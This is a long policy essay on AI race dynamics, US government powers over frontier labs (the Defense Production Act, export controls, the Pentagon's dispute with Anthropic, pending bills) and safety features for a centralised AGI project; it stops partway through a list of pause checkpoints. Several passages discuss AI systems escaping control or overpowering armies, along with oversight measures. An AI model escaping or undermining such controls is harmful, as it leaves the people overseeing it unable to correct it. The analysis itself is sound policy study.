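The domestic labs are close together, but neither minds much if the other wins, since the loser would still live under the same government and laws. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win at just under 0.4, which is better for the rival than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the leader chose 0.4, the rival would gain nothing by overtaking. The foreign rival is further behind than the domestic one, but it considers losing as bad as a disaster, so the leader has less room for caution. Under such full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so merging the domestic labs helps only if the lead over the foreign rival is more than 0.4.

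This comparison assumes that the foreign rival wasn't putting pressure on anyone before the merger. If it had been racing all along, 0.3 behind the leading lab, that lab would already have dropped to a safety level of 0.3. The merger would then change nothing, unless pooling the labs' resources lengthened the lead. So the model gives a reason to oppose a merger only if the merger provokes the foreign rival or slows the home side.

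In the model, each team chooses once and can't respond as the race unfolds. Nobody can regulate the race, agree to slow it, steal a rival's work or bomb its data centres. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a safer product can also win customers. It assumes that a disaster is never worse than the victory of the most hated rival, which is strange if the disaster is human extinction. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm, so a reckless project that comes second is harmless. Nobody knows how to measure D or e for real labs. The model is useful for seeing which way the pressures push, but a government can't use it to determine whether a particular merger would make the world safer.

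### Racing at home and racing with China

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that having one Western project instead of several would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and a government could restrain several labs through regulation without merging them.

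Regulation works well in the Armstrong model as long as the same law covers every lab. If both domestic labs had to keep safety at 0.8, neither could undercut the other. But a foreign rival 0.3 behind in capability could win by lowering its safety to just below 0.5. Domestic rules can therefore replace a merger only to the extent that the foreign rival is far behind or isn't racing.

Forethought also points out that competition can produce races to the top. Rival labs have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives along with the bad ones. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one is probably an example of such a race, though a discouraging one, because Anthropic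 later weakened its own framework partly on the grounds that others hadn't kept up. Customer demand also does little to reduce the most serious risks, because very few customers can judge whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the labs' compute should speed up American development and lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would reduce the pressure to hurry and leave more time to slow down later, at the point where AI is becoming dangerous. Forethought lists several things that could cancel this out:

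- China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it faster.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.
- China might try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place.
- If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

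The last point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's case for a state project. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend part of its advantage on safety. In the Armstrong model the leader does exactly that, because it wants to avoid a disaster and takes every precaution its lead allows. A real government might not. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. (Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

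There is also some doubt about whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also say the United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. People who think the race is real point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*), but a company's plans are weak evidence of a state's. If China isn't racing yet, the worry about provoking it is strongest, because announcing a merger as a national effort to win could prompt China to start.

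Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China and would not greatly reduce the danger of AI taking over. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, mostly by concentrating power, but holds this view loosely. It says it could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, or if regulation of several labs failed in practice. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who put it much higher would give more weight to anything that might reduce racing. Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. If several labs remain, one of its suggestions is that a central body approve the training of any significantly more capable model.

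### More projects, more chances

Several projects might be more dangerous than one even if none of them were racing. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes control and does irreversible damage, the risk is 5 percent with one project and about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴) with four. If attack is easier than defence, three well-behaved systems may not be able to protect anyone from the fourth. The Armstrong model leaves out this risk because it includes only the winner's system.

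Disagreement makes the problem worse. Even if all labs try to be responsible, they will differ about what is safe, and the least cautious will go first. Rendall and colleagues apply this idea, known as the unilateralist's curse, to states as well as companies. A single project would at least have one group making the decision.

The calculation depends heavily on the chances of failure being independent, and they probably aren't. The leading labs train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that ruins one model may well be in the others. If the failures always came together, four projects would be no riskier than one. The risk also depends on how many dangerous systems organisations build, as well as how many organisations there are. A merged project that trained a new frontier model every few months would add risk each time, and it would reduce the total risk only if it built fewer models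 than the separate labs would have.

A good project could also help the rest. One lab might find a reliable way to control its models and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every developer became more careful. With a single project, everything would depend on that project being the good one. But a reliable control method would be commercially valuable, so a company might not share it. The argument that each extra project adds another chance of something going wrong seems stronger against copycat projects than against a second serious one. Going from six projects to two removes a lot of risk, while going from two to one removes less and also removes the only outside check.

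### The Manhattan Trap

The case for a national project usually starts from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that it is a reason not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care about their own survival above all.

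An advantage that decisive would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. China or Russia would then have reason to see a nearly finished American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack the data centres to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race them. They might not know how far the project had got, but its power use, construction and supply chains would be very hard to hide. Or they might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

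A project that survived this stage would still have to control the AI it had built. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve faster than rivals could follow, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system able to overpower every army. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

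The argument about war is the least certain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, especially while many politicians consider superintelligence science fiction. But they acknowledge that this could change if an explosive rise in capabilities became visible, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Cuban missiles.

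Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears that the other will. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected value is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back whenever q is greater than 1/9. Because this threshold is so low, even inspections that are far from perfect could give both countries enough confidence to hold back.

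That conclusion depends heavily on those payoffs, however, and the same paper contains an example that supports the opposite one. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that both countries would still prefer a world in which neither built it, and that an agreement could get them there. In the example, that holds only if each country can be confident enough in the other.

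The best reply to the trap builds on this weakness. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, ask when a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and c the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first. If one accelerates, the cautious one's chance falls to x and the other's rises to 1 − x. The gain from accelerating is then

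(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If this is negative, the game has the structure that Katzke and Futerman describe, and mutual caution can last. If it is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated. The assumption of a decisive advantage raises c, as *The Manhattan Trap* shows, but it also raises A − B, the cost of coming second. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that c rises by more than A − B. Their argument is strong against anyone who thinks racing is safe, but weaker against someone who thinks the danger is moderate and defeat would be permanent.

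In the repeated version of the game, the two countries also benefit from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. If caution brings them greater benefits than haste during that time, both can hold back even when the final prize is worth racing for. As AGI gets closer, these interim benefits count for less relative to the prize, so an agreement is most likely to break down just when it is most needed. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that risks which build up along the way could instead create conditions for cooperation.

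The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates when a country would benefit from racing against a rival that has stopped. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. Two heads of leading labs, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put that chance at 10 percent or more. But cooperation is fragile when the chance is just above 10 percent. Under the post's assumptions, a country that puts the chance of disaster at 11 percent should hold back only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. At 20 percent, being 44 percent sure is enough.

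Much therefore depends on whether a country could cheat. Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, calls any arms-control deal in a tight race unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Unlike a country hit by nuclear weapons, one that learns too late of a rival's superintelligence may have no means to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman reply that the enormous data centres needed for such a project would be visible from outside. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

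A merger that gave the United States a commanding lead would not necessarily persuade China to stop. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses between pausing and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing. If the winner gets everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states could both pause, provided they trust each other. If one state instead has a lead of 0.2, it pauses but the weaker state races, because racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from about 12 percent to about 38 percent and it has little to lose.

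## How a government can take control of private labs

A government that wanted to merge the labs, or slow them down, would need legal power over companies it doesn't own. American officials already have a lot of it, under laws that Congress wrote mostly for other industries. Most of these powers let officials stop a lab from doing something. Very few let them make a lab build what they want, and no court has settled how far those few apply to AI.

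### Purchasing, exports and blacklists

The government's mildest tool is purchasing. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the lab accepts its terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. A lab can avoid such terms by turning down the contract, and Congress can overrule them by law. Officials could also use purchasing to promote safety. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would bar agencies from using frontier models that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation.

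Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence to send a technology abroad, and refuse it. They can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. A lab with millions of users may not know which of them are foreign, so a rule about foreigners could force it to cut off everyone. But Commerce can't use an export rule to make a lab train a model or hand over its weights. It is also unclear whether letting someone query a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never move. Courts have little room to intervene, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the review that other agencies' decisions face. A lab challenging an order would have to argue that it was unconstitutional or went beyond the Act.

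A supply-chain designation lets officials blacklist a named supplier from sensitive government computer systems and make contractors exclude it from their work on those systems. Congress wrote the laws behind it mainly to keep sabotaged or bugged technology out of government systems. Officials can't use the designation to stop a lab from selling to private customers or to make it sell to the government. The indirect damage may still be large, because many of a lab's big customers also work for the Pentagon and may drop the lab to be safe. Courts can strike down a designation, as one did in 2026.

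### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, goes further because part of it can compel a company to work for the government. Three of its seven original titles remain.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defence orders first, force companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods and services | Yes |
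| Title III | Buy, lend and promise future purchases to expand production | Yes |
| Title VII, information | Require companies to report on their work | Yes |
| Title VII, voluntary agreements | Let rival companies plan together for defence, with some protection from antitrust suits | No |
| Title VII, foreign investment | Block foreign purchases of American companies or set conditions on them | No |

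The least controversial power in Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's if a lab is short of computing capacity. Agencies already use this power routinely, including for software. The power to force a company to accept a contract, or to allocate its services on conditions the president chooses, is much broader and much less tested. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used allocation otherwise.

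The main legal uncertainty is whether the Act can make a company supply something it doesn't already make. Some agencies have said it can. Baker argues that Congress needed to say so clearly if it meant that, and didn't. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also grown more sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, which is partly why it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's case therefore weakens as an order moves from demanding priority for an existing product towards demanding a new one.

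Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer companies money, which they can turn down. Trump has used it to authorise support for petroleum production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York had received funds. A president could probably support power stations for data centres in the same way.

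President Biden used Title VII's information power to make AI labs report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, in an order that Trump later rescinded. Advocates of a slowdown might find Title VII's voluntary agreements most useful. In June 2026 Trump invoked them so that arms manufacturers could work together on munitions shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes. If a president judged that cooperation served national defence, labs that chose to join a similar agreement might be able to share security methods or coordinate the timing of dangerous work.

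When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the Act was due to expire in September 2026. On December 5 it was still in force, with six days left. The president signed a stopgap spending law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the signed law extended.

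The Act's renewal is uncertain. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that the House voted 216 to 212 for its annual defence bill, which would renew the Act through 2031. The Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*, Representative Joe Courtney predicts another stopgap funding bill that would run into March, and Congress could use it to extend the Act again. If the Act lapses, the government loses the Act's power to compel but can still make voluntary agreements and review foreign investment.

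Congress renewed the Defense Production Act for five years in 2014 and for six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. It now extends the Act by a few weeks at a time, which makes the law a poor basis for a long research programme. Congress may also narrow the Act. An amendment proposed for the defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would stop presidents from using Title I to control the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. That would make it hard to turn the Act into a permanent system for approving models.

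### Shares, licences and seizure

The government's stakes in companies give it very different amounts of power. When it bought into Intel, it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has much more power over US Steel through a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. The government used its foreign-investment power under the Defense Production Act to get that share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

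A lab that sold itself to a foreign buyer could face the same bargain. Otherwise the government needs a willing seller. Even a very large purchase of Anthropic shares on the stock market wouldn't give the government control, because the founders keep a majority of the vote on almost everything. Congress may also limit government stakes in private companies. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defence panel wants guardrails on the Pentagon's stakes, an oversight board and regular briefings.

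Under a licensing system, a lab needs permission before a release, so officials no longer have to find a reason and a legal power to stop each dangerous one. The licensing agency can require tests or better security as a condition of the license, but it can't make a lab build anything, since the lab can choose not to apply. Only Congress can create a general licensing system, and labs could challenge a refusal in court.

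Seizure is the strongest tool, and one president tried it without approval from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. Harry Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons, so on April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks.

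Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met those conditions and called the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

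Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

A president who wanted to seize a lab today would have fewer laws to rely on than Truman had, because the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapsed in 1953. The other law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a facility whose owner refuses a military order. But it covers orders for articles and materials, and a court might decide that access to a model over the internet is neither. Congress could pass a new law, and might do so quickly in a crisis. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed in 1916.

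Even with a law behind it, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means market value. Temporary control can count as a taking. The government ran coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it cover operating losses at one of them. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during World War II, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Court ruled that the payment had to reflect the customers the owner lost as well as the use of the building and machines. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court treated trade secrets as property, so closely guarded model weights would probably qualify too.

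Owners can dispute the price and the government's legal authority to take the lab, but they can't refuse to sell if that authority is sound. The duty to pay still affects which tool officials choose, because ordinary regulation usually requires no compensation, even when it is expensive for the company. Buying a leading lab would cost an enormous amount, and its researchers could resign soon afterward. A government that mainly wants a say over releases therefore has good reason to leave the company privately owned.

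### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first big test of these powers was about military use. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally accepted those limits, but they clashed with Hegseth's January memorandum. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to agree to the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work too.

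Rozenshtein shows that the strength of the threat depended on what Hegseth would order. He might have demanded the same Claude model without the restrictions in the contract. The government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell unrestricted access to anyone, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the Act's very broad language on allocation slightly favours the government.

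An order to retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to use an older and weaker law to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. Anthropic could also have argued that training choices are a form of speech, so forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled that question.

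Refusing a valid order under the Act is a crime, so the sensible course for a lab is to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Many companies would rather give in to the threat of an order than let the dispute get that far. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible.

Anthropic held out, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it is odd to call a supplier dangerous while claiming, as the earlier threat implied, that national defence can't do without its product. Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security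 risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any lab, because every developer that runs its own model can change the model's behaviour with an update. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a security risk, officials could threaten any of these developers with a designation whenever a negotiation went badly. The California ruling limits this threat somewhat, because it shows that a lab can win if it proves that officials were punishing it for its views. Neither ruling decided whether the government can force a lab to retrain a model.

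### The June order and GPT-5.6

The second test was about which models the public could use. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which led the company to block access to both. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to explain its legal basis and review process, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Liccardo, Bipartisan Lawmakers Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. They also asked what evidence the department had required and how it would apply its standards in future, according to their press release, which Capitol Releases archived. They wanted an answer by June 26. The government lifted the order on June 30.

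The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, but less harshly. After OpenAI showed officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans, the officials asked the company to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI dropped its planned open launch. Sam Altman announced this as "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned government approval into a regular step before release.

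That description of what happened seems right, but a real licensing system would have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal a refusal, and OpenAI had none of these. In theory, OpenAI could have ignored the request, since the June executive order makes pre-release reviews voluntary, but by July every lab had seen what Commerce could do to a model it objected to.

In August, five Democratic senators complained about both episodes. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) calls the administration's responses haphazard. In their letter (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), the senators argue that rigorous and predictable reviews need a law, and warn that unclear rules could weaken the incentive to build and use American models. Someone who thinks the models are dangerous could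 also want such a law, because officials who can stop a release without giving reasons can also approve one that way.

### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed the term "soft nationalisation" in 2024, before any of this happened. They argued that the popular idea of a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic, and expected the US government to take control step by step, choosing whatever combination of measures met its security concerns at the time. They thought it would act because American labs were ahead, the labs' models would soon matter for national security, and Washington had long treated technological superiority as essential.

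Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures, including monitoring a lab's daily operations, vetting its customers, limiting its compute, restricting where its researchers can work and buying its shares. Each group ranges from light regulation to near-direct control. They thought full nationalisation was possible but would be a last resort, because it would go against the free-market beliefs of American policymakers and because the labs were closely tied to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each.

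The paper's central prediction has held up well. Within two years, officials had used existing laws and informal pressure to influence who could use two labs' models, without owning either company. But the prediction is rather easy to satisfy. It covers nearly everything between leaving the labs alone and buying them outright, so it doesn't help much in guessing what officials will do next.

The events fit less well with the idea that control grows steadily. The June order lasted 18 days, and a court struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations. Cheng and Katzke expected governments to choose legally feasible measures, but in 2026 officials acted first and left judges to decide afterwards what was legal. The Pentagon dispute also went against the usual assumption that state control means more caution, because the government wanted to remove the limits the lab sought on military use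 of its model.

One of Cheng and Katzke's reasons for doubting full nationalisation has weakened too, because free-market principles do little to restrain an administration that holds shares in 40 companies. The cost and the legal obstacles remain, but they might not prevent nationalisation if officials were frightened enough. If most of Congress came to believe that a lab was about to build something that could overpower the state, Congress could authorise a seizure and work out how to pay for it later. Cheng and Katzke's account works best while officials regard AI as one serious security problem among several.

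They also predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. This prediction has mostly held so far, because the government has delayed releases but has not interfered with training. Some members of Congress now want to change this.

### Three bills and OpenAI's blueprint

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for replacing improvised control with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. OpenAI had published its own blueprint on June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic.

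| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators based inside the labs | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval a lab needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
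| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus periodic checks by outside assessors that it certifies | Only the lab |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three bills and the only one that deals directly with the speed of development. Its evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally as well as before release, which matters because several of the incidents of 2026 involved models that labs were still testing. The bill would also let CAISI cap how fast a lab's capabilities grow, or how much the lab puts into developing them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Labs would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

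The MONITOR Act comes closest to a traditional licence. Hashim and colleagues describe it as effectively formalising what the Trump administration already does. It would at least give labs a known procedure, though much would depend on how independent the verifiers were of the companies they checked.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the version that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. That version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even if the lab used it only internally, but it would have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. The revised version doesn't override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally backed it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

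OpenAI's blueprint is less like these bills than it sounds. It argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and it would make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The lab would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it was short of staff or computers, the lab could release the model without penalty. The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety, whereas all three bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

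The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the test in this design is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Congress could therefore disable the system by underfunding one small agency. The institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier labs and government testers might be faster and more independent. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harm to give labs a reason to comply, but it doesn't specify what a lab would be liable for.

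OpenAI argues that CAISI shouldn't have the power to block releases because a new agency should build up expertise before it takes on more. That concern is fair, since an inexperienced agency might hold up harmless models for months. But the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 within weeks of the blueprint, so denying CAISI the power leaves release decisions to whichever officials have leverage at the time.

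On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block models that independent testers find unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested giving outside evaluators in the labs access similar to an employee's, and possibly making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

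Timing may matter as much as the powers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, which is the threshold Anthropic announced in November, those 18 months would bring three years of normal progress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new under secretary 180 days to write its main rules, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint sets no date for compulsory testing, which would begin once CAISI had enough skilled staff and equipment.

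Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that no federal bill of this kind had become law by late November. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

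## How a state project would be organised

All three bills in Congress would leave the research to private companies. A government that wanted to direct the research would need an organisation to carry it out. The United States already has a standard form for this, the contractor-run laboratory, which the government owns and funds but a company or university operates.

### The contractor-run laboratory

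The country's 41 contractor-run research centres spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it federal money, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, by the federal statistics agency NCSES.

To set up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a federal agency must first establish that neither its own staff nor private industry could do the work as effectively. It also needs enough in-house expertise to judge the results. The agency then signs an agreement with an operator for up to five years and can renew it after a review, as Gallo explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a guide for Congress. Operators tend to stay for a long time. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has run under the same contract since the mid-1960s.

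The Energy Department sponsors 16 of the centres, more than any other agency. It sets each laboratory's research objectives and its rules on safety, security and spending, while the operator manages the daily work, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The scientists work for the operator, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to them. Avoiding those limits was a major reason for the arrangement when it began in the Second World War, and it would matter even more for AI researchers.

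The government carries most of the financial risk. *National Laboratories* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes contracts under which the Energy Department pays all of a laboratory operator's allowable costs. The operator mainly risks losing its fee and its next contract, and a smaller fee is a mild penalty for a mistake with a dangerous AI model. Between 2006 and 2016 the department spent almost $193 billion on contracts of this type, and GAO found three cases in which an operator received half or less of its available fee because of a major accident or safety and security failures.

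The department keeps a field office at each laboratory to supervise the work, but since 2002 it has relied more on information that the operators collect about themselves. Critics disagree about whether it supervises too little or too much. GAO has listed parts of the department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2013 three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that officials were approving and double-checking decisions that scientists should make. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months after secrets were mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The closure cost $370 million, and one that long might leave a private AI lab permanently behind its competitors.

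An AI laboratory of this kind would fit the rules awkwardly. Private companies already build frontier models, so the sponsoring agency would have to argue that they can't do it safely or securely enough. Every year since 1993 Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new centres, so the Energy Department would be a likelier sponsor. These centres are allowed to see other companies' secrets but can't use that access to compete for federal research contracts. Gallo notes that the ban on competing doesn't cover the parent company. An AI lab that operated the site would therefore have a conflict of interest, because it could bid against rivals whose secrets its own staff had seen, unless the contract kept the site separate from the rest of the lab.

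### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Ownership and contracts don't determine what happens when a partly trained model behaves alarmingly. The most detailed answer is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

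The first is a set of reporting rules. Technical teams report at regular intervals, each time they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The threshold for reporting is well below the one for stopping, so that leaders hear about a problem before it becomes an emergency. Teams send urgent warnings through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

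Staff who think the project is making a mistake would also have a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to resolve disputes, whereas some government channels only make sure that leaders hear a complaint. It would work like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. The employee stays anonymous, can have a representative argue the case, and can appeal.

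The second feature is the power to pause. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, though a longer halt needs more senior approval. There are also planned checkpoints:

- before training starts
- after the main phase of training, before the model is refined for use
- before staff use the model internally
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power

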